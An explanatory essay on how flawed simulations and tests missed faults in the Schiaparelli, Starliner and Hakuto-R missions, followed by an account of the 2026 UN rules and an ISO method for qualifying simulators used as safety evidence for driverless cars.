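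The motion sensor measured how fast the capsule was turning, and the software added up these measurements to calculate which way the capsule was pointing. When the turning rate exceeded the sensor's range, the sensor set a warning flag. While the flag was set, the software calculated as if the capsule were turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, but it was actually swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second. The calculated direction was therefore off by about 165 degrees, as if the capsule were almost upside down.

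The team believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. If the highest measurable rate was 200 degrees per second, for example, the error after 15 milliseconds would have been about 3 degrees. At that rate, the error would take about 0.8 seconds to reach 165 degrees.

To calculate the altitude $h$, the software combined the distance $r$ measured by the radar with the angle $\theta$ between the capsule's axis and the vertical:

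$$h = r\cos\theta.$$

With $r = 3.7$ kilometres and $\theta = 165$ degrees, $h$ is about $-3.6$ kilometres, which would put the lander underground. The software had no check for negative altitudes. It compared the radar with the motion sensor and detected a mismatch, but its designers had planned only for a faulty radar. After five seconds it used the radar because landing without the radar was impossible, and it continued to use the wrong angle.

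The altitude was now below the threshold for releasing the parachute. The software then decided when to stop the engines from the lander's energy per kilogram,

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 + gh,$$

where $v$ is its speed and $g$ is Martian gravity. With $h$ at $-3.6$ kilometres, the lander would have had to fall at more than 160 metres per second for $E$ even to reach zero. The engines therefore stopped after three seconds, the shortest time the software allowed.

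The parachute model left out rapid changes in the canopy's area and sideways movement as the parachute opened. The inquiry concluded that the changes in area alone could explain the violent swinging. In NASA's experience, such effects grow quickly above Mach 1.4, and Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about Mach 2.05. Curiosity's planners had reduced these effects by lowering its parachute speed from Mach 2.05 to Mach 1.70. After the crash, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the deployment with a more detailed model, and the turning rate exceeded the sensor's range in many runs.

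The main contractor had written the sensor model instead of getting it from the supplier. When the sensor arrived, nobody measured how long the flag lasted or later tested how the sensor behaved beyond its range. The test bench included a real sensor, but engineers could not feed it simulated motion, so they used it only to check the wiring and the signs of its signals.

ESA later fed the faulty data into a simulation of the control system, which reproduced the early parachute release and the brief engine firing, according to an ESA statement carried by RocketSTEM. The simulated control system was therefore accurate enough to show the failure when given that data.

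### Starliner: an incomplete run

Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the space station and launched it without a crew on 20 December 2019. The capsule was supposed to set its mission clock from the one on its Atlas V rocket during the final countdown, when the rocket's clock has the correct launch time. A coding error made the capsule read the rocket's clock hours too early. SpaceNews reports that Starliner's clock was off by 11 hours.

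Starliner had to fire its engines about half an hour after liftoff to reach a stable orbit. By then its clock showed more than 11 hours, so the software skipped the firing as already past. Controllers sent the command to fire, but a poor radio link delayed it, and Starliner used so much fuel that it could not reach the station. It landed safely two days later.

Boeing had tested the mission in separate pieces. Its joint simulations with the rocket's operator ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, before the timing error had any visible effect. John Mulholland, Boeing's manager for Starliner, said in Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* that running the simulations a few minutes longer would have exposed the error. A single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and the team considered shorter tests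 more logical.

Splitting a test is legitimate if the pieces fit together. Let $E_1$ be the set of states in which the launch phase can end, and $S_2$ the set of starting states from which engineers have tested the next phase. The two tests cover the whole flight only if

$$E_1 \subseteq S_2.$$

A spacecraft's state includes its clock reading. Engineers presumably started Starliner's orbital tests with the clock set correctly, since a wrong setting would have revealed the problem. But the launch software left the clock 11 hours off. The launch and orbital software could therefore pass their separate tests even though the complete mission failed.

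Boeing's engineers then looked for other errors while Starliner was still in orbit, and found one in the software for discarding the service module, the section that carries the main thrusters. After separation, the module needed a different map of its thrusters and valves, but the developers had left it out. Without it, the module could have hit the crew capsule. The ground test had missed this because the real thruster controller was in New Mexico for an engine test, and the emulator used in its place was also wrong. Once the controller was back in the laboratory, engineers confirmed the fault and sent a correction about three hours before landing.

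### Hakuto-R: a missing scenario

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its first Hakuto-R spacecraft in the Moon's Atlas Crater on 26 April 2023. As the lander crossed the crater's rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed too much from the software's estimate.

The developers had included a filter to protect the lander from a broken sensor. In simplified form, it rejected a reading whenever

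$$|h_{\text{measured}} - h_{\text{estimated}}| > \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. ispace (2023) found that after the jump at the rim, the software treated the sensor as faulty and blocked its readings from then on. It could therefore no longer use them to correct its estimate.

When its estimated altitude reached zero, the Hakuto-R lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was still about 5 kilometres above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell. Under lunar gravity, a fall from that height takes about 79 seconds and ends at about 127 metres per second.

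The software on Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R failed in a similar way. On both landers, it detected a conflict between two sources of information, and its designers had assumed that the altitude sensor would be at fault in such a conflict.

ispace had run many landing simulations, but it changed the landing site after completing its main design review in February 2021. The simulations did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Accounts differ on how late the change came. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* puts it several months before the launch in December 2022. Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, reports that ispace's technology chief, Ryo Ujiie, said the company chose the site only a month before launch. It had tested extensively for the previous site, which lay on a plain.

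### What could have caught the faults

The inquiries and companies named these remedies:

| Fault | Type | What they said was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli's false altitude | Wrong model | A better parachute model, worst-case analysis, tests of the sensor beyond its range, and checks for impossible values |
| Starliner's clock | Incomplete run | A joint simulation that continued to the first engine firing |
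| Starliner's thruster map | Wrong model | A test with the real controller |
| Hakuto-R's rejected readings | Missing scenario | Simulations that covered the terrain on the route |

None of the investigations recommended more runs of the same kind, which would probably not have helped with Starliner or Hakuto-R. More joint launch simulations would still have stopped before Starliner's missed engine firing, and more simulated Hakuto-R descents over a plain would still not have included a crater rim. Schiaparelli is less clear. At least one simulated descent had produced a turning rate above 150 degrees per second, and Tolker-Nielsen criticises the team for not investigating what could happen at higher rates. More runs might have produced a few rates beyond the sensor's range. But if the simulated sensor cleared its flag after 15 milliseconds, as the team expected of the real one, the simulated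 lander would probably still have landed safely.

A falsification program might have done better if it could vary the sensor's output directly, including how long the flag lasted, but its users would first have had to doubt the 15-millisecond figure.

The published findings do not discuss formal proof, so we can only infer whether it would have helped. ESA's software specialists found that Schiaparelli's software had behaved as specified, even reproducing a harmless sign error from the specification. Engineers could therefore have proved that the code matched its specification, as was done for seL4, without preventing the crash. Hakuto-R's filter also did what its designers intended. A model checker might have found both faults if engineers had required that the engines never stop high above the ground and had included unexpected sensor behavior or terrain in the model. It would have missed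 them if the model contained the same assumptions as the simulators.

Proof looks more promising for Starliner's clock. The requirement that the spacecraft not read the rocket's clock before the final countdown is a rule about the order of events, like the locking rules that SPIN checked for the Remote Agent. But someone would have had to write that rule down, and Mulholland said the team had not recognised how much depended on the clock.

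Human review could have helped in all three cases if the reviewers had the right knowledge. NASA's parachute specialists knew about the forces missing from Schiaparelli's model. Starliner's engineers found the faulty thruster map within two days once they had reason to look. At ispace, even a reviewer who didn't understand the filter could have asked which simulations were no longer valid after the landing site changed.

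Hardware tests would have helped only if they reproduced the relevant conditions. ESA had cancelled a high-altitude drop test of Schiaparelli's parachute, but the inquiry found that this test would have missed the problem because it was subsonic. Spinning the motion sensor beyond its range and timing how long its saturation flag stayed set would have been much simpler and probably more useful. Testing Hakuto-R's rangefinder alone would not have revealed the problem, because the rangefinder worked.

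### Later missions

The Schiaparelli inquiry made 16 recommendations, including rejecting negative altitudes, analysing worst cases as well as random ones, and asking NASA to check the parachute model for the next ExoMars lander. That lander was also to have a different motion sensor, according to Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent*. It never flew because Russia was building it and ESA ended their cooperation in 2022, so the changes have not been tested on Mars.

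ispace widened its landing simulations, but its second lander also crashed, in June 2025. ispace (2025) traced the crash to its laser rangefinder. The device gave no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile from the ground, and the flight data showed no fault in the software or engines, as Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*, reports. By then the lander was too low to slow down in time. It carried a different rangefinder from the first mission because the supplier had discontinued the old model, according to Moon Monday. More varied terrain in the simulator would not have exposed a hardware fault like this. SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* reports that ispace expected to spend about $10 million more on a sturdier landing system and further testing.

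A joint NASA and Boeing team made 80 recommendations for Starliner, 21 of them about testing and simulation. *CST-100 Update* (2020), a reprinted NASA release, says the recommendations included a complete test before every flight, using as much real flight hardware as possible. Boeing also reviewed about a million lines of code. Its first full rehearsal simulated the mission from 26 hours before launch, according to SciTechDaily. Starliner reached the station on its second uncrewed flight, in May 2022.

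On Starliner's first flight with astronauts, in 2024, thruster problems temporarily left it unable to move forward as it approached the station. NASA later brought it back empty and returned the two astronauts on a SpaceX capsule. The Space Review describes a 2026 investigation report that found thrusters had also failed on both uncrewed flights. Tests before Starliner's first flight, in 2019, had already shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification limits, and NASA had accepted the risk. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that NASA's administrator said earlier Starliner investigations had often stopped at the direct cause of a fault. Boeing and NASA plan another flight without a crew, but Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* reports that they have not yet resolved the last propulsion problems.

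## The 2026 United Nations rules: when a regulator may rely on a simulation

The teams behind Schiaparelli, Starliner and Hakuto-R largely judged for themselves whether their simulations were good enough, but makers of driverless cars will increasingly have to convince a regulator that theirs are. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless systems. The rules allow manufacturers to use simulation as evidence if they show that the simulator is credible.

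The forum is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), though China, Japan and the United States also take part. It approved two texts with the same technical requirements, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because vehicle rules fall under two treaties with different member countries.

### Legal status

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The regulation is not yet in force. According to a treaty notification from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, between late July 2026 and late January 2027. It would then apply at once in every member country that has neither objected nor chosen to wait.

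Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Twelve parties, including China, the European Union and the United States, voted for it on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session reports in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). The regulation doesn't bind any manufacturer directly. Each party is expected to start bringing some or all of it into national law, or to explain in writing why it can't, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley Austin thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text, though its regulators may borrow ideas from it. China is preparing national rules with more detailed provisions.

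### What a manufacturer has to show

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must run an audited safety management system as long as the cars are in use, monitor the cars on the road and fit them with a data recorder. They must also write a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at night. The argument would be that it detects them early enough and brakes hard enough, and the evidence would be test results.

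The safety case applies to the system's operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to drive, such as certain city streets in dry weather. Within those conditions, the system must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", and its driving must not cause a collision. The rules set no numerical threshold for either requirement. Under draft guidance in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, it is up to manufacturers to explain how they compare the system with such a driver, and no method is presumed better than another.

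Evidence has to come from simulation, track tests and real roads. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs of Regulation No. 185. The manufacturer must describe how it found and chose its test scenarios, which have to include ordinary driving, emergencies and faults in the car. It must also set a target for how much of the operational design domain the tests will cover. Assessors judge the combined coverage of all three kinds of test, so one kind can fill a gap in another. If the simulator can't reproduce wet leaves on the road, for example, the manufacturer can test that condition on a track.

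A total mileage doesn't show which conditions the car encountered. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that "miles driven is not evidence". The paragraphs it quotes don't fully support that conclusion, because driving on real roads is one of the three required kinds of test.

A coverage figure is limited by the manufacturer's list of conditions. Five levels of light, four road surfaces, ten speeds and six kinds of pedestrian give 1,200 combinations. A manufacturer that simulates all of them has covered 100 per cent of its list, but the figure doesn't account for fog if fog isn't on the list.

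Neither Sidley's analysis nor the paragraphs in Foretellix's article mention formal proof. A manufacturer could presumably include one in its safety case. For instance, a proof that a monitor always leaves the vehicle room to brake would support a claim about following distance. The manufacturer would still have to carry out all three kinds of test.

### Checking a simulator, step by step

An earlier United Nations regulation, on systems that assist a human driver, has an annex on judging a "virtual toolchain", meaning a simulator with its models and supporting software. The annex covers what the toolchain can represent, how accurate it is, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent and whether it suits its purpose.

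London, who works for the simulator vendor rFpro, summarises the new rules in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*. Manufacturers must document a simulator's scope, limits, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, estimate its numerical errors, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. The simulator's quality must be proportionate to the risk, but the rules set no minimum accuracy.

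For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car, travelling at 50 kilometres per hour at night, will stop for an adult who steps out 30 metres ahead. It might want to test 20,000 variations of this scenario in a simulator.

It begins with the intended use: dry streets with street lamps, speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour, and adults on foot. Children and rain are outside the simulator's scope, even if it can draw them.

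The next step is to identify the sources of error. As with the braking monitor, a car at speed $v$ covers $vt$ in the time $t$ it takes to detect the pedestrian and start braking, then $v^2/2b$ while braking at rate $b$, so its stopping distance is $D = vt + v^2/2b$. With $v = 13.9$ metres per second, $t = 0.7$ seconds and $b = 8$ metres per second squared, $D$ is 21.8 metres. An error of 0.1 seconds in $t$ changes $D$ by 1.4 metres, while if $b$ is really 7.5, $D$ grows by only 0.8 metres. The camera model therefore needs the closest attention, because it largely determines $t$. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) recommends a separate handbook for each sensor model to document its credibility. The simulator's update interval can also cause numerical error. If it updates every 0.05 seconds, it may register a detection 0.05 seconds late, which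 adds 0.7 metres to $D$. Engineers can check for this by halving the interval and seeing how much the results change.

The manufacturer then compares the simulator with physical tests. *Correlation of Software-in-the-Loop Simulation with Physical Testing for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes this comparison at Volvo Cars, where engineers adjust each simulated run until the car's set speed and the other road user's path match those on the track. Otherwise, the stopping distances might differ only because the dummy set off half a second earlier in one of the runs.

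Suppose the manufacturer makes ten matched pairs of runs with a dummy in light clothing and ten with one in dark clothing:

| Clothing | Average stopping distance, track | Average stopping distance, simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 22.4 m | 21.8 m | 0.6 m |
| Dark | 27.3 m | 23.8 m | 3.5 m |

When the dummy wears dark clothing, the simulated car stops 6.2 metres short of it on average, and the real car only 2.7 metres. The manufacturer has to explain the difference. Recordings show that both cars braked equally hard, but the simulated camera recognised the dummy 0.25 seconds earlier than the real one did.

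The manufacturer could correct the camera model and compare it with new track runs. Agreement with the old runs would be weak evidence if engineers had used them to make the correction, as happened with the handover robot. Alternatively, the manufacturer could remove dark clothing from the simulator's scope and test those cases on the track. It can't remove dark clothing from the car's operational design domain, because it can't control what pedestrians wear.

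Even the good match for light clothing could be a coincidence. Suppose the simulated camera were 0.2 seconds too quick and the simulated brakes reached only 6.5 metres per second squared instead of 8. At 50 kilometres per hour, the first error would shorten the stopping distance by 2.8 metres and the second would lengthen it by the same amount, so they would cancel out. At 30 kilometres per hour, the simulated car would stop 0.7 metres too early. Engineers should therefore compare detection and braking separately, at several speeds.

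The manufacturer also has to allow for variation between runs. Say the ten differences for light clothing have an average of 0.6 metres and a standard deviation of 0.8. If they follow a bell curve, there is a 95 per cent chance that the next difference will be less than

$$0.6 + 1.83 \times 0.8 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{10}} = 2.1 \text{ metres},$$

where 1.83 is the standard statistical factor for ten measurements. A simulated car that stops with less than 2.1 metres to spare should not count as having passed.

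These figures apply to one version of the car and one version of the simulator. If the manufacturer fits new headlamps or a supplier updates the camera model, someone has to decide which comparisons to repeat. ispace changed its landing site without adequately simulating the new terrain, and a carmaker could similarly change the headlamps without repeating the comparisons they affect.

### A common method for qualifying simulators

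The UN rules let manufacturers decide how to make these checks. In November 2026 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a common method, ISO/PAS 34506:2026. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reports that the method qualifies a virtual test environment by examining its performance, development process and usage.

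Performance is how well the simulator reproduces reality, so the 3.5-metre error would count against it here. The development process covers how the simulator's makers built it, which presumably includes how they test new versions. Usage covers what people do with it. For example, an engineer could get worthless results by using an accurate, carefully built dry-road simulator to simulate a wet road.

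Manufacturers can use the method to support an application under Regulation No. 185, but it doesn't replace the regulation's requirements. The policy lead at Wayve, a driverless-car company that contributed to the standard, hopes the standard will expand to cover the latest simulation methods.

### NASA's standard after Columbia

NASA had written its own standard for judging simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after losing the space shuttle Columbia and its crew of seven in 2003. Insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, calibrated on debris hundreds of times smaller than the foam. Crater predicted that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program usually overestimated damage. The foam had broken a panel on the wing's front edge,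 made of a material that Crater did not model, and Columbia broke apart on its return.

The standard, which NASA issued in 2008 and has since revised, requires analysts to warn decision-makers when they have used a model outside its limits. In the 2008 version, analysts also rate the results from 0 to 4 on eight factors, including the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and the qualifications of the people involved. For validation, a model scores 2 if it agrees with experiments on simple component problems, 3 if it agrees with experiments on the problem of interest, and 4 if it agrees with data from real operation. The pedestrian simulator might score 3 for light clothing, since the manufacturer has compared it only with track tests.

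NASA's standard doesn't set a minimum score for every project either. The scores help managers decide how far to trust a result, and managers who accept a low score at least do so knowingly. Under Regulation No. 185, an authority outside the company makes that decision.

### The dispute over pass marks

Associations of carmakers and parts suppliers welcomed the UN rules because a safety case leaves room for innovation. A shuttle bus that never exceeds 20 kilometres per hour needs different tests from a lorry on a motorway, so a fixed list would suit one of them badly.

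Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, objects that a comparison with a hypothetical human driver is not enough without objective criteria. It is also concerned that in the United States, where no authority approves cars before sale, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless somebody independent checks them.

Carmakers also object to the criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents them in the United States, supports the global regulation but points out that it never defines "sufficient" validation, so testing could go on indefinitely. The Alliance also finds the section on simulators far too prescriptive, because it covers even the qualifications of individual staff. Both organisations want a measurable standard, Consumer Reports so that regulators can hold a manufacturer to it, and the Alliance so that manufacturers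 know when they have done enough.

One reason for leaving out an accuracy threshold, London suggests, is that a simulator's accuracy depends on how its users configure it, which makes two simulators very hard to compare. An industry group is working on common measures. A threshold would do little good, however, if the manufacturer alone chose the tests. In the pedestrian example, a tolerance of 5 per cent would accept the simulator for light clothing (an error of 3 per cent) and reject it for dark clothing (13 per cent), but a manufacturer that tested only light clothing would pass.

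Supporters can answer that assessors don't have to accept the manufacturer's choice. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an engineering standards body, would have assessors request extra scenarios and run their own tests to check the accuracy of the manufacturer's results. Road tests that nobody can repeat exactly would be exempt from these checks. The checks will be few compared with the number of simulated runs. If 1 per cent of the manufacturer's results are wrong, an assessor who repeats 20 scenarios at random has only an 18 per cent chance of finding an error, and would need to repeat about 300 for a 95 per cent chance. An expert who picks the difficult cases could do much better. The Alliance doubts that outside testers have the technical capacity to judge complex scenarios, while Consumer Reports wants independent experts or the regulator to judge them.

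Monitoring after launch is the remaining safeguard. The FIA, the international motoring federation, considers the rules a beginning and expects the true test to be experience on the road (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). Consumer Reports asks companies to report miles driven as well as crashes, since calculating a crash rate requires both. Such reports can show that a simulator underestimates risk, but only after the cars are in traffic, and for the risk of death that may take hundreds of millions of miles.
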